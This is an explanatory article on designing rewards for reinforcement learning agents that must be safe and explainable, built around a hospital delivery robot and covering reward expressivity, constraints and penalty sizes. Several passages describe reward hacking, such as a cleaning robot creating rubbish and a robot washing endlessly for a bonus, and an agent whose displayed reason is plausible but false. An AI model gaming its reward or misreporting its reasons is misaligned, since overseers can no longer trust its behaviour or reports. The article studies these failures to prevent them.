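# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning agents that must act safely and explainably

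## What is being asked of an agent that must be safe and explainable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error rather than from instructions. It tries an action, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Researchers have used the method to train a Go program that beat a world champion, and engineers apply it to robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Outside games, designers usually want more than a high score. Some events must never happen, and the people who work beside the machine need to understand what it does and why.

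The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent occupies a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and issues a reward r. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state; it may name one action outright or give each action a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

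G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

For example, a robot that carries supplies around a hospital might move among 20 positions, earning 10 for a delivery to a ward and losing 1 per step. Without discounting, a delivery that takes k steps has a return of 10 − k, so the best policy takes the shortest route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward for a delivery four steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so discounting adds to the penalty for delay.

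The hospital also has a hygiene rule that the robot must never enter the ward after visiting the isolation room unless it has washed in between. Staff who see the robot turn away from the ward with a delivery on board must be able to tell why. The numbers above include neither requirement. Washing is a four-step detour that cuts the undiscounted return from 10 − k to 6 − k, so a robot that maximises return will skip it.

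A common learning algorithm, Q-learning, shows why the numbers matter so much. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Each update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Over many trips, the value of a delivery spreads back from the ward door into the corridors. The update has no term for infection or for what a nurse would think, so the designer has to include anything that matters in the reward, r, or add to the method.

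### Turning wishes into numbers

Reward design turns a person's wishes into those numbers. The field's working assumption, the reward hypothesis, is that maximising a sum of rewards can capture any goal. Even if this is true, someone still has to find the right rewards, and this has often been done badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out that the standard textbook devotes four paragraphs to designing a reward when no performance measure is already available. They then used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare an imagined car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

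In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox gives an example in which a car that crashes outscores one that stays parked. The crashing car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0. The two driving rewards that passed the test did poorly on a harder one. Knox and colleagues estimate that none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager, although one came from a racing game and was not meant for real roads.

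In a survey of 24 experts that Knox reports, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, adjusted the reward values when they disliked its behavior, and trained it again.

A reward can fail because it omits something that matters, and the agent then does not take that thing into account. The hospital robot's current reward has this problem. A reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward by behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2025) repeats the textbook case of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and can make more rubbish in order to collect it. A hasty repair of the hospital reward could cause the same problem. If the designer adds a bonus of 5 for each wash, and the robot can leave the basin and return in four steps, every round trip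 nets 1 point and the robot can wash all day without delivering anything. Knox and colleagues object that the word "hacking" unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed target.

### Three separate obstacles

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives an influential list of nine obstacles between laboratory successes and working products. Several concern engineering, such as scarce data and slow sensors. Three others are safety constraints that the system should never or rarely violate, unspecified or multi-objective reward functions, and operators' desire for explainable policies and actions. The paper lists these three separately, though discussions of trustworthy machines often group them as if one remedy might serve for all.

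A medical example in the follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), shows why constraints, unclear rewards and explainability are separate entries, since solving one does not solve the other two. A program that suggests treatments must respect dosage limits and a patient's allergies, which are constraints. It must also weigh aggressive treatment against what the patient can tolerate, and the reward is unclear because no one may be able to say exactly how to do this. Doctors also need to understand the program's longer-term goals before they can choose a strategy with it.

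The follow-up turned eight of the nine obstacles into test environments with measurable scores. It left out explainability because an objective evaluation of it "is not trivial". This affects how to weigh the evidence, because researchers can count safety violations but have to ask people whether they understood an explanation.

### Kinds of safety requirement

"The robot must be safe" can mean several things that require different mathematics. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common numerical formulations and mentions rules in formal languages separately. The table groups the main kinds, with hospital examples.

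| Requirement | Hospital example | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a state | Keep out of the operating theatre | No visits to a listed set of states, or an expected number of visits below a limit |
| Avoid a sequence | No ward after isolation without a wash between | A rule on the order of events |
| Limit a total | Stay within an energy budget for the shift | Expected total cost ≤ limit |
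| Limit the chance of any violation | A collision on at most one shift in 1,000 | Probability of at least one violation ≤ limit |
| Limit every step | Never exceed walking pace | Cost ≤ limit at each step, with certainty |

A limit on a total suits quantities that add up, but not collisions, because safe behavior at other times does not make up for one. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives energy consumption as an example of a quantity to limit in total, and reserves step-by-step limits for avoiding accidents and damage.

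Two robots can also have the same average number of violations but different chances of committing any. Suppose robot A makes ten forbidden entries on one day in a hundred and none on the others, while robot B makes a single forbidden entry on one day in ten. Both average 0.1 entries a day, so a cap on the average treats them the same, but the chance of a bad day, with at least one forbidden entry, is 1% for A and 10% for B. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. A designer can therefore limit the probability by capping the expected number, which is easier to handle in training, but this can be stricter than necessary. If the hospital tolerates a bad day 5% of the time, A is acceptable, yet a cap of 0.05 on the expected count would rule it out.

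The hygiene rule is harder to write down than the others because it is a sequence rule. The robot must enter the ward to make a delivery, but whether it may enter depends on where it has been, which cannot be determined from its current position. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can state such a rule exactly, though incorporating the rule into training takes more work.

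A designer must also decide how strictly the agent has to meet the requirement. A penalty is a negative reward for unwanted behaviour, and the agent can trade it against gains elsewhere. A constraint is separate from the reward and requires the agent to maximise its return while keeping a cost below a stated limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested a blended approach on simulated walking and balancing tasks, using a reward that combined task success with the number of constraints satisfied. As they gave the constraints more weight, the agents soon took account of them, but too much weight quickly harmed task performance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also observe that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

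The rule may have to apply during training as well as to the finished policy, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes errors as it learns. If the hospital robot learns in a simulator, its unwashed entries harm nobody, and only the finished policy needs to follow the rule. If it learns in the building, each unwashed entry could harm someone. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the strict case, in which constraints must hold with probability one even during training, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as settings that call for it.

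Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods do not guarantee safety during training or after deployment. At each update, their own method considers only changes that should keep the policy within its safety limit, and picks the one closest to the change that would most improve performance. If training starts from a safe policy, the method guarantees with high probability that any violation stays below a bound. This bound shrinks as the agent gathers more trial runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. The team trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. The results were encouraging, but the team says that some of the assumptions behind the guarantee did not hold in those experiments, so the guarantee does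 not cover them.

### Three meanings of explainability

Explainability is the vaguer of the two demands. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify them. His scheme sorts methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action) and how they explain it. For reward design, it is more useful to sort them by the designer's goal, which may be any of three things.

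Whoever has to check or repair the system needs a reward they can read. Devidze defines interpretability as how easily humans can understand and diagnose the reward function, and lists debugging and protection against tampering among the reasons for it. Knox recommends rewards whose total means something. With a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the total is the negative of the travel time. The hospital's delivery reward is nearly as clear, since it totals ten minus the number of steps. Readability can make training harder, because a simple reward may give the agent less detailed feedback to learn from.

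One requirement is **behaviour that observers can understand**, even if they never see the reward. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) clarifies the overlapping terms for this. Explicable behaviour is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. Legible behaviour lets the observer quickly work out which goal the agent is pursuing. Predictable behaviour leaves little doubt about how the agent will reach its goal. All three depend on what the observer believes. In one of the paper's small grid examples, a robot's protruding arm might hit a wall on the straight route, so a roundabout route may suit it better, but an observer who does not know about the arm would think the robot had chosen badly.

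The washing detour has the same structure. A nurse who watched the robot leave the isolation room expects it to head for a basin, but a nurse on the ward who only sees it turn away at the last corner may well report a fault. If two basins are equally close, even the nurse who expects a wash cannot say which way the robot will go, so its behaviour is explicable but not predictable. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes all these notions as strategies for handling the same asymmetry between what the human knows about the robot and the robot's actual model and plans.

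The agent's stated reasons must be true. Suppose the robot's screen reads "washing after isolation room". That explanation is faithful only if the robot made the detour because it had visited the isolation room. It might instead have learned to pass the basin on every trip, in which case the message would be plausible and reassuring but wrong. One check is to send the robot to the ward without a visit to isolation and see whether it still detours to the basin.

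An agent can meet one of these three requirements without meeting the others. A chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise has a reward anyone can read, but even a grandmaster may not understand its moves. A robot can behave exactly as staff expect while its screen displays a false reason for its actions. When a paper reports that it has made an agent explainable, readers need to know which of the three it measured, and on whom.

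### Built in or added afterwards

A designer can address both safety and explainability during training or afterwards. Training can produce a policy that is itself safe or understandable. After training, a shield can block or replace unsafe actions as the agent acts, and a separate method can provide post-hoc explanations. Saulières makes this distinction for explainability, separating policies that are readable by design, such as sets of rules, from methods that explain a finished, opaque policy from outside.

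Mestres and colleagues grant that filters on single actions can guarantee the safety of the combined system, but object that filters do not address how to find a good policy within the safety limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect designers to add a watchdog to a learned controller, but argue that the controller must also account for the constraints, or it may settle into solutions that rely on the watchdog.

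A hospital robot trained with the hygiene rule would have learned to go and wash before entering the ward. A robot trained only on deliveries and given a shield later would drive straight from isolation to the ward and stop at the door when the shield blocked it. It may not have learned a route to the basin, and staff would have to explain why it had stopped.

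## Why can one reward number per step fail to express these requirements?

The hospital robot skips its wash because its reward does not account for washing, so the natural remedy is to look for better reward values. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, an agent can pursue any goal by maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If so, suitable values exist.

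Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why this matters so much to the field. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build an intelligent machine.

A memoryless reward, which depends only on the current step, is also practical because it lets an algorithm such as Q-learning work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. A reward that depended on the whole past would be much harder to learn from, because the number of possible pasts multiplies with every step.

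### The argument at the ward door

Suppose each robot's state consists of its position and whether it is carrying a delivery. Two robots reach the ward door, each carrying a delivery. Both have been in the isolation room, but only one has washed since. Their states are identical, and in a Markov decision process the future depends only on the current state and the actions taken from there. A memoryless reward also gives both robots the same reward for the same future.

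Let E be the best expected return from the door onwards if a robot enters, and X the best if it turns away. Each has a single value that applies to both robots. The rewards they have already collected may differ, but this cannot affect the choice. If the washed robot arrives at step m with a total of W, and the unwashed robot at step n with a total of U, their prospects are:

| | Enter | Turn away | Advantage of entering |
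|---|---|---|---|
| Washed | W + γᵐE | W + γᵐX | γᵐ(E − X) |
| Unwashed | U + γⁿE | U + γⁿX | γⁿ(E − X) |

The two advantages always have the same sign. The hygiene rule requires a positive advantage for the washed robot and a negative one for the unwashed robot, so no memoryless reward on these states can express it.

Moving the reward elsewhere does not help. A bonus at the basin raises W but does not change E − X, so a robot that arrives unwashed still does best by entering. A penalty for entering the ward lowers E for both robots, so a penalty large enough to keep the unwashed robot out also keeps the washed one out, and deliveries stop.

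A policy that depends only on position and load also can't distinguish a washed robot from an unwashed one. If the basin is down a side corridor, the robot has to turn into that corridor when it is unwashed and drive past when it is washed. With this policy, it will either never wash or go back to the basin every time it returns to the junction.

### What counts as a task

The ward door is one case of a general result. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. They consider three ways in which Alice might define the task:

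- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher expected return than every policy outside it.
- **An order on policies.** Alice might call some policies excellent, some adequate and some unacceptable, and the expected returns must follow that order.
- **An order on trajectories.** Here Alice ranks sequences of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

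For each definition, Abel and colleagues proved that there is at least one environment and one task that no memoryless reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and only the policy that takes action 2 in both states is forbidden. In a simple version, either action moves the agent to the other state. V₁₂ is the expected return of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and V₁₁, V₂₁ and V₂₂ are defined the same way. Since the action in one state doesn't affect the reward in the other, each return is the sum of two parts, one for each state.

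Under the strict criterion, which Abel and colleagues call "equal", all acceptable policies must tie for the best return. V₁₁ = V₂₁ implies that the two actions are worth the same in the first state, and V₁₁ = V₁₂ implies that they are worth the same in the second. V₂₂ must then equal the others, so the forbidden policy is also optimal.

The looser "range" criterion lets acceptable policies have different returns as long as each return is higher than the forbidden policy's. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 easily satisfies this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are V₁₁ = 10, V₁₂ ≈ 5.3, V₂₁ ≈ 4.7 and V₂₂ = 0. But a fully trained Bob will always choose action 1, even though Alice had no preference among the three acceptable policies.

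In the hospital example, a robot that has visited isolation can wash at the basin or walk past it, and then enter the ward or turn away. Only entering the ward without washing is forbidden. A reward that meets the range criterion must therefore make turning away better than entering for a robot that hasn't washed. Without memory, the reward can't distinguish that robot from one that has washed, so it must make turning away better for both. The best policy is then to wash and turn away, which breaks no rule but is unacceptable because the ward gets no supplies.

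Some tasks fail under both criteria. If Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in exactly one of the two states, V₁₂ and V₂₁ must both exceed V₁₁ and V₂₂. But V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂, because both sides add up the same four parts. Similarly, the instruction "always move in the same direction" fails on a grid because any mixture of two optimal policies' actions is also optimal.

Alice can find out whether her task is one of these. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards,

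J = Σ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a)

where ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. "This policy must beat that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that collects the inequalities and either returns a reward that satisfies them all or reports that none exists.

Researchers tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed with one reward number per step, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the problem is not confined to contrived examples, but they don't show how often it arises in practice, because random sets are a poor guide to what designers want.

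The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment. This matters because, as Abel and colleagues proved, a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A reward that works in one hospital may therefore fail in another with a different floor plan.

### Several goals in one number

Designers often start with several rewards, perhaps one for deliveries and another for safety, and want to merge them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that there is only one way to do it. Suppose a rule ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on k separate rewards. If any single memoryless reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum does:

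R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

In the proof, each Jᵢ is a linear function of the same visit counts, and so is J, the return on the merged reward. If J depends on the visit counts only through J₁, …, Jₖ, it must be a linear combination of J₁, …, Jₖ.

This rules out goals of the form "maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or none does. For example, suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most 0.10 collisions a day, and has three policies to choose from.

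| Policy | Deliveries a day | Collisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0.05 |
| Brisk | 12 | 0.10 |
| Rushed | 20 | 0.20 |

The hospital ranks brisk first, cautious second, and rushed last because it breaks the limit. A weighted sum gives each policy a score of deliveries − w × collisions. No value of w produces the hospital's ranking, because brisk beats cautious only if w is below 40, and cautious beats rushed only if w is above 66.7.

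The best plan under this limit is a mixture. If the robot is cautious on two days in three and rushed on the other, with the days chosen at random, it averages exactly 0.10 collisions and 13.3 deliveries, which beats the brisk plan. A mixture's weighted sum always lies between those of the plans it combines, so an agent that maximises a weighted sum never has a reason to mix.

Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Most people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by making each extra unit count for less. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no memoryless reward can transform another reward's returns in this way across all possible trajectories. It can only rescale or shift them, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged.

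Skalse and Abate's third kind of task concerns what the agent could do. They call these tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a return possible, even if it never goes back. Whether a return is possible depends on how the environment works.

An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment. The designer of the hospital robot could list every position from which the robot cannot return to its charger, such as the far side of a self-locking fire door, and penalise those positions. But the list would be wrong if someone changed the locks. Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment.

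They suggest a remedy, which they did not build or test, in which the agent also learns how easily it could return from each state and includes this estimate in its reward. This could be worth the extra work for a robot that trains in simulation. If the simulator understates some danger, a robot that stays away from places where an accident is possible has a margin of error that one trained only to avoid accidents lacks.

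### Asking for only one good policy

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that these tests are too demanding. A hospital needs one good policy and may not care how the reward ranks the rest. By that standard, reward almost never fails. For any policy that names one action in each state, a reward of 0 for the named action and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate prove this themselves and call it "rather trivial".

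They prefer to compare whole rankings because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The hospital will get an imperfect policy, so it matters whether the reward favours the safer of two imperfect ones. Bowling and colleagues also object that if the designer must already know the right action in every state, the agent has nothing left to work out.

The reply also does not apply to the hospital robot as described, because the robot's position alone does not determine what it should do. In some layouts, position would be enough. For example, if the basin stood on a ring corridor that the robot could follow from isolation to the ward, a fixed route past the basin would comply, and a suitable reward could make that route optimal. The robot would then wash on every trip, whether or not it had been in isolation.

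### Adding memory to the state

A better remedy for the hospital is to add to the state whether the robot has been in isolation since its last wash. The 20 positions become 40 combinations of position and cleanliness. Washed and unwashed robots at the door are then in different states, so they can receive different rewards. With a penalty of 5 for entering the ward contaminated, an unwashed delivery returns 5 − k, where k is the number of steps on the direct route, while a delivery with a wash returns 6 − k.

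The early paper *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an algorithm that turns a decision process with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable logic, into an equivalent one with memoryless rewards. Reward machines are a later form of this idea, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory for this purpose.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to find the smallest sufficient memory for planning over a fixed number of periods. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan that might follow, and remain equivalent after any further step. If the hospital cares only about what happens next, this test sorts all the ways of arriving at the ward door into two groups, clean and contaminated. Other rules need much more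 memory, such as a limit on the energy used in a shift, which requires a running total.

Rewarding behaviour that staff can understand also requires memory. A nurse's expectations of the robot depend on what she has seen it do, so to reward the robot for meeting them, the designer would need a state that records what each observer has seen.

A reward can express a rule correctly without making the rule visible. At the ward door, the value of entering and the value of turning away are each a single number that combines hygiene, delay and delivery. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a value such as 4.3 means nothing by itself, since different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) questions whether reward maximisation supports the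 interpretability that verification requires.

### The conditions under which the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the hypothesis by finding exactly which goals a memoryless reward can express. They treated a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories. They proved that a memoryless reward and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

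| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if only as equals | Staff cannot weigh a patient's dignity against a faster delivery |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option does not change their order | A limit on average collisions |
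| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as a middling one | A disaster that no gain could justify risking |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it | The hygiene rule |

In symbols, if u is the value of a history and t is a step placed before it, the fifth condition is

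u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Let A be "enter the ward" and B "turn away". With nothing before them, A is better. Put an isolation visit in front of both and B is better, so γ(t) would have to be negative. Bowling and colleagues find the same fault in the task of taking action 1 in exactly one of two states.

They reject another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. The policies produce identical histories, so on this account neither is preferable. This seems right for a safety rule, which concerns what happens.

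If a goal in the table breaks only the fifth condition, a reward that depends on the full history can still express it. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough to give every history h a value u(h). The designer can then set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changed the value of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the right total for any such goal. This reward may need a perfect record of the past, which could be impossible to store.

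The hygiene rule belongs in this group, and so do some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1, with the goal of making its total vary as little as possible between runs. It should choose the opposite of what it received, so it must remember what that was.

If a goal breaks one of the first four conditions, no amount of memory will help. The clearest case is a limit on an average, and Bowling and colleagues' example of it reduces to two kinds of history. A greedy history earns 1 but scores −1 on a second measure, while a careful one earns 0 and scores +1. The goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping the average second score at 0 or above. An even chance of the two histories meets the limit and a guaranteed greedy history does not, so the even chance is better. Replacing half of each option with the careful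 history turns the even chance into one part greedy to three parts careful, which earns 0.25 on average. It turns the guaranteed greedy history into an even chance, which meets the limit and earns 0.5. The second option is now better, which violates independence.

Giving the robot memory does not let a single reward express a limit on average collisions, because memory records only what has happened in the current run. Whether the robot may take a risk today under that limit depends on what it would have done in all the other runs that could have happened. Memory does help when a limit applies to each run separately. If the robot must never use more than a set amount of energy in any one shift, keeping a running total turns the limit into a set of states to avoid.

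Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make the same distinction for animals. A single reward can handle an animal whose priorities change with hunger or thirst, because its bodily condition can be part of the state. But if an animal must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget, no single maximised reward can represent its goal. They also doubt completeness, arguing that evolution produces ways of life that nobody can rank against each other.

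Abel, who worked on both the 2021 and the 2023 results, now treats reward as one of many languages for expressing goals. Abel and Ho compare these languages and list constrained goals, ranked goals and temporal logic as more expressive than memoryless reward. They add that the choice also depends on how easily an algorithm can compute with each language, and memoryless reward does well by that measure.

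### When safety has no price

Many people would say that some accidents are so bad that no number of deliveries could justify even a slightly higher chance of one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this condition Safety First and show that it violates continuity. A gamble with any added chance of disaster, however small, is worse than every safe option, but it becomes acceptable when that chance is zero, with no point in between where the two are equal.

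They proved that such a preference needs two numbers in a fixed order of priority. An agent first compares its options by the probability of avoiding disaster, and uses reward only to break ties. In their example, an agent with four steps left crosses a grid in which some cells carry a 10% chance of disaster. It takes the safer direction even when that means giving up a large reward on the other side, and goes for the larger reward only when both directions are equally safe.

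These ranked goals satisfy independence, and they always have a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state and is best from every starting point. Under a limit on an average, the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on the starting point.

However, a robot that gives safety strict priority will stay parked if every trip carries a tiny risk of a serious collision. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals permitting no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

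They also point out that their result concerns goals stated independently of any environment. In a known, fixed environment, a single number may be enough for a particular task. The hospital robot with a record of its washes may be such a case. A penalty of 5 still allows contaminated entry, but in that building it is large enough that the robot gets more total reward by washing.

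## How large must a penalty be to keep an agent out of danger?

The simplest way to build safety into a reward is to penalize the agent for unsafe events. A penalty of 5 for contaminated entry was enough for the hospital robot with a record of its washes, but a slightly smaller one would also work. If contaminated deliveries still earn the delivery reward and there is no discounting, a penalty of p gives an unwashed delivery a return of 10 − k − p, compared with 6 − k for a delivery after washing. Washing gives the higher return whenever p is above 4, the amount the detour subtracts from the return.

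### Chance and delay

The figure rises when a violation is only a possibility. Suppose a visit to isolation contaminates the robot one time in ten, the robot cannot tell, and it pays the penalty only if a swab taken at the ward door later tests positive. Skipping the wash now costs 0.1p on average, so p has to exceed 40. If washing also fails one time in ten, a washed robot still carries contamination into the ward 1% of the time. The wash then lowers the risk by nine percentage points rather than ten, and the threshold becomes 4 / 0.09, or about 44. In general:

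p > (cost of the safer choice) / (reduction in the probability of a violation)

The remaining 1% also limits how large the penalty can be. A washed delivery three steps away is worth 3 − 0.01p. If the robot can refuse a job for a return of 0, any penalty above 300 makes refusing the better choice. The designer has to set the penalty between 44 and 300, because below that range the robot skips the wash and above it the ward gets no supplies.

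Delay raises the penalty threshold when later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain contamination, the threshold rises from 4 to about 6.9, because washing also postpones the reward for the delivery. If the hospital applies the penalty 20 steps after the delivery, when the laboratory reports, the threshold is about 57, and if it does so after 40 steps, the threshold is about 465.

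### The Minmax penalty

These sums require the designer to know what the agent could gain by misbehaving. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest one that always gives an optimal policy with the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. They bound it with two properties of the environment:

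- **Diameter (D)** is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from the worst starting state and under the slowest policy that still finishes.
- **Controllability (C)** is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state.

If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a penalty larger than the following is enough:

p = (R_max − R_min) · D / C

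The product (R_max − R_min) · D is the most task reward that one policy could gain over another before the episode ends. If an optimal policy were less safe than some alternative, its probability of ending badly would be at least C higher, so its expected penalty would be at least p · C larger. That would outweigh any possible gain in task reward, so the policy could not be optimal. The hospital formula has the same form, but it uses the task reward actually lost by taking the detour instead of the largest possible loss.

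The team uses a short chain of positions to show the effect of penalty size, and a chain small enough to work out by hand has two positions, A and B, between a danger and an exit:

danger – A – B – exit

The agent moves one place left or right. Each ordinary step has a reward between −1 and 0, and entering the danger has a reward of −p, where p is the penalty. The slowest route to an end takes two steps, so D = 2. Nothing is random, so C = 1 and the formula gives a penalty of 2. If every ordinary step has a reward of −1, an agent at A receives a total of −2 by walking to the exit. It therefore steps into the adjacent danger if the penalty is below 2 and goes to the exit if the penalty is above 2.

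The team first presented this figure as exact, meaning that any smaller penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards were. The same chain is a counterexample. If the last step into the exit has zero reward, the agent loses only 1 in total reward on the walk from A, and a penalty of 1.5 keeps it safe.

The formula can set a higher penalty than necessary even when the designer does not know the task rewards in advance and must prepare for the worst. For example, adding a ten-step, one-way corridor that leads to the exit and has no route to the danger raises the diameter to 10, which also raises the calculated penalty. But nothing changes at A or B, where any penalty above 2 still works for every reward in the range.

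By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had weakened the claim. They give lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every environment. The formula is best read as a cautious overestimate of the penalty.

### Learning the penalty during training

An agent in a large environment does not know D or C, so the team replaced them with value estimates the agent already computes. In the latest version of the method, described in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever it makes an unsafe transition, it receives the difference between them as its penalty. The rule changes only the rewards, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and it adds no new setting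 to tune.

The difference stands in for (R_max − R_min) · D because, without penalties, the values of two states can't differ by much more than that. The rule also partly accounts for chance, because penalties lower the estimated values, which raises the next penalty. Suppose values span 10 points before penalties, and the worst state leads to danger half the time even under the best policy. The penalty p then settles at 20, where p = 10 + 0.5p. It grows without limit as the unavoidable chance of danger approaches 1.

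The team tested an earlier form of the rule in a grid world with lava. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, smaller ones produced agents that ended up in the lava, while larger ones made training take longer. The learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. The team then made the agent slip, so its moves did not always go as chosen. Without slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough. When the agent slipped up to half the time, it learned a larger penalty and a longer, safer route. It still failed more often because it started beside the lava, and no policy could remove that risk.

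A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks where the agent had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The team added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and two methods that limit a separate measure of safety violations. The other three methods earned high returns, but their runs were short and likely to end in a collision. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but got lower returns.

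This is good evidence that a single reward can produce cautious behaviour, but the comparison put the competing methods at a disadvantage. They had a cost limit of zero, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that such methods usually have a large allowance, for example 25. The ranking may not hold for tasks that tolerate some cost. The single-reward method also assumes that an unsafe event ends the episode and that all such events are equally bad, so it treats breaking a vase the same as hitting a baby.

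### When a finite penalty is certain to work

An agent can make failure unavoidable long before it receives the penalty. For example, if a car is moving too fast to stop before a wall, no action can prevent the crash. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) treat such states as already lost. They use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever, and study how large the penalty for failure must be to keep an optimal agent inside it.

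They proved that a finite penalty is always enough if the environment has no randomness and there is some limit T on how long failure can take once it is inevitable. An agent that leaves the kernel may collect good rewards on its way to failure, and discounting shrinks the penalty by γᵀ. The penalty therefore has to satisfy, roughly:

best rewards on the way to failure − γᵀp < worst return for an agent that stays safe

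For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the full formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 23 when failure takes at most 10 steps and about 2,150 when it can take up to 50.

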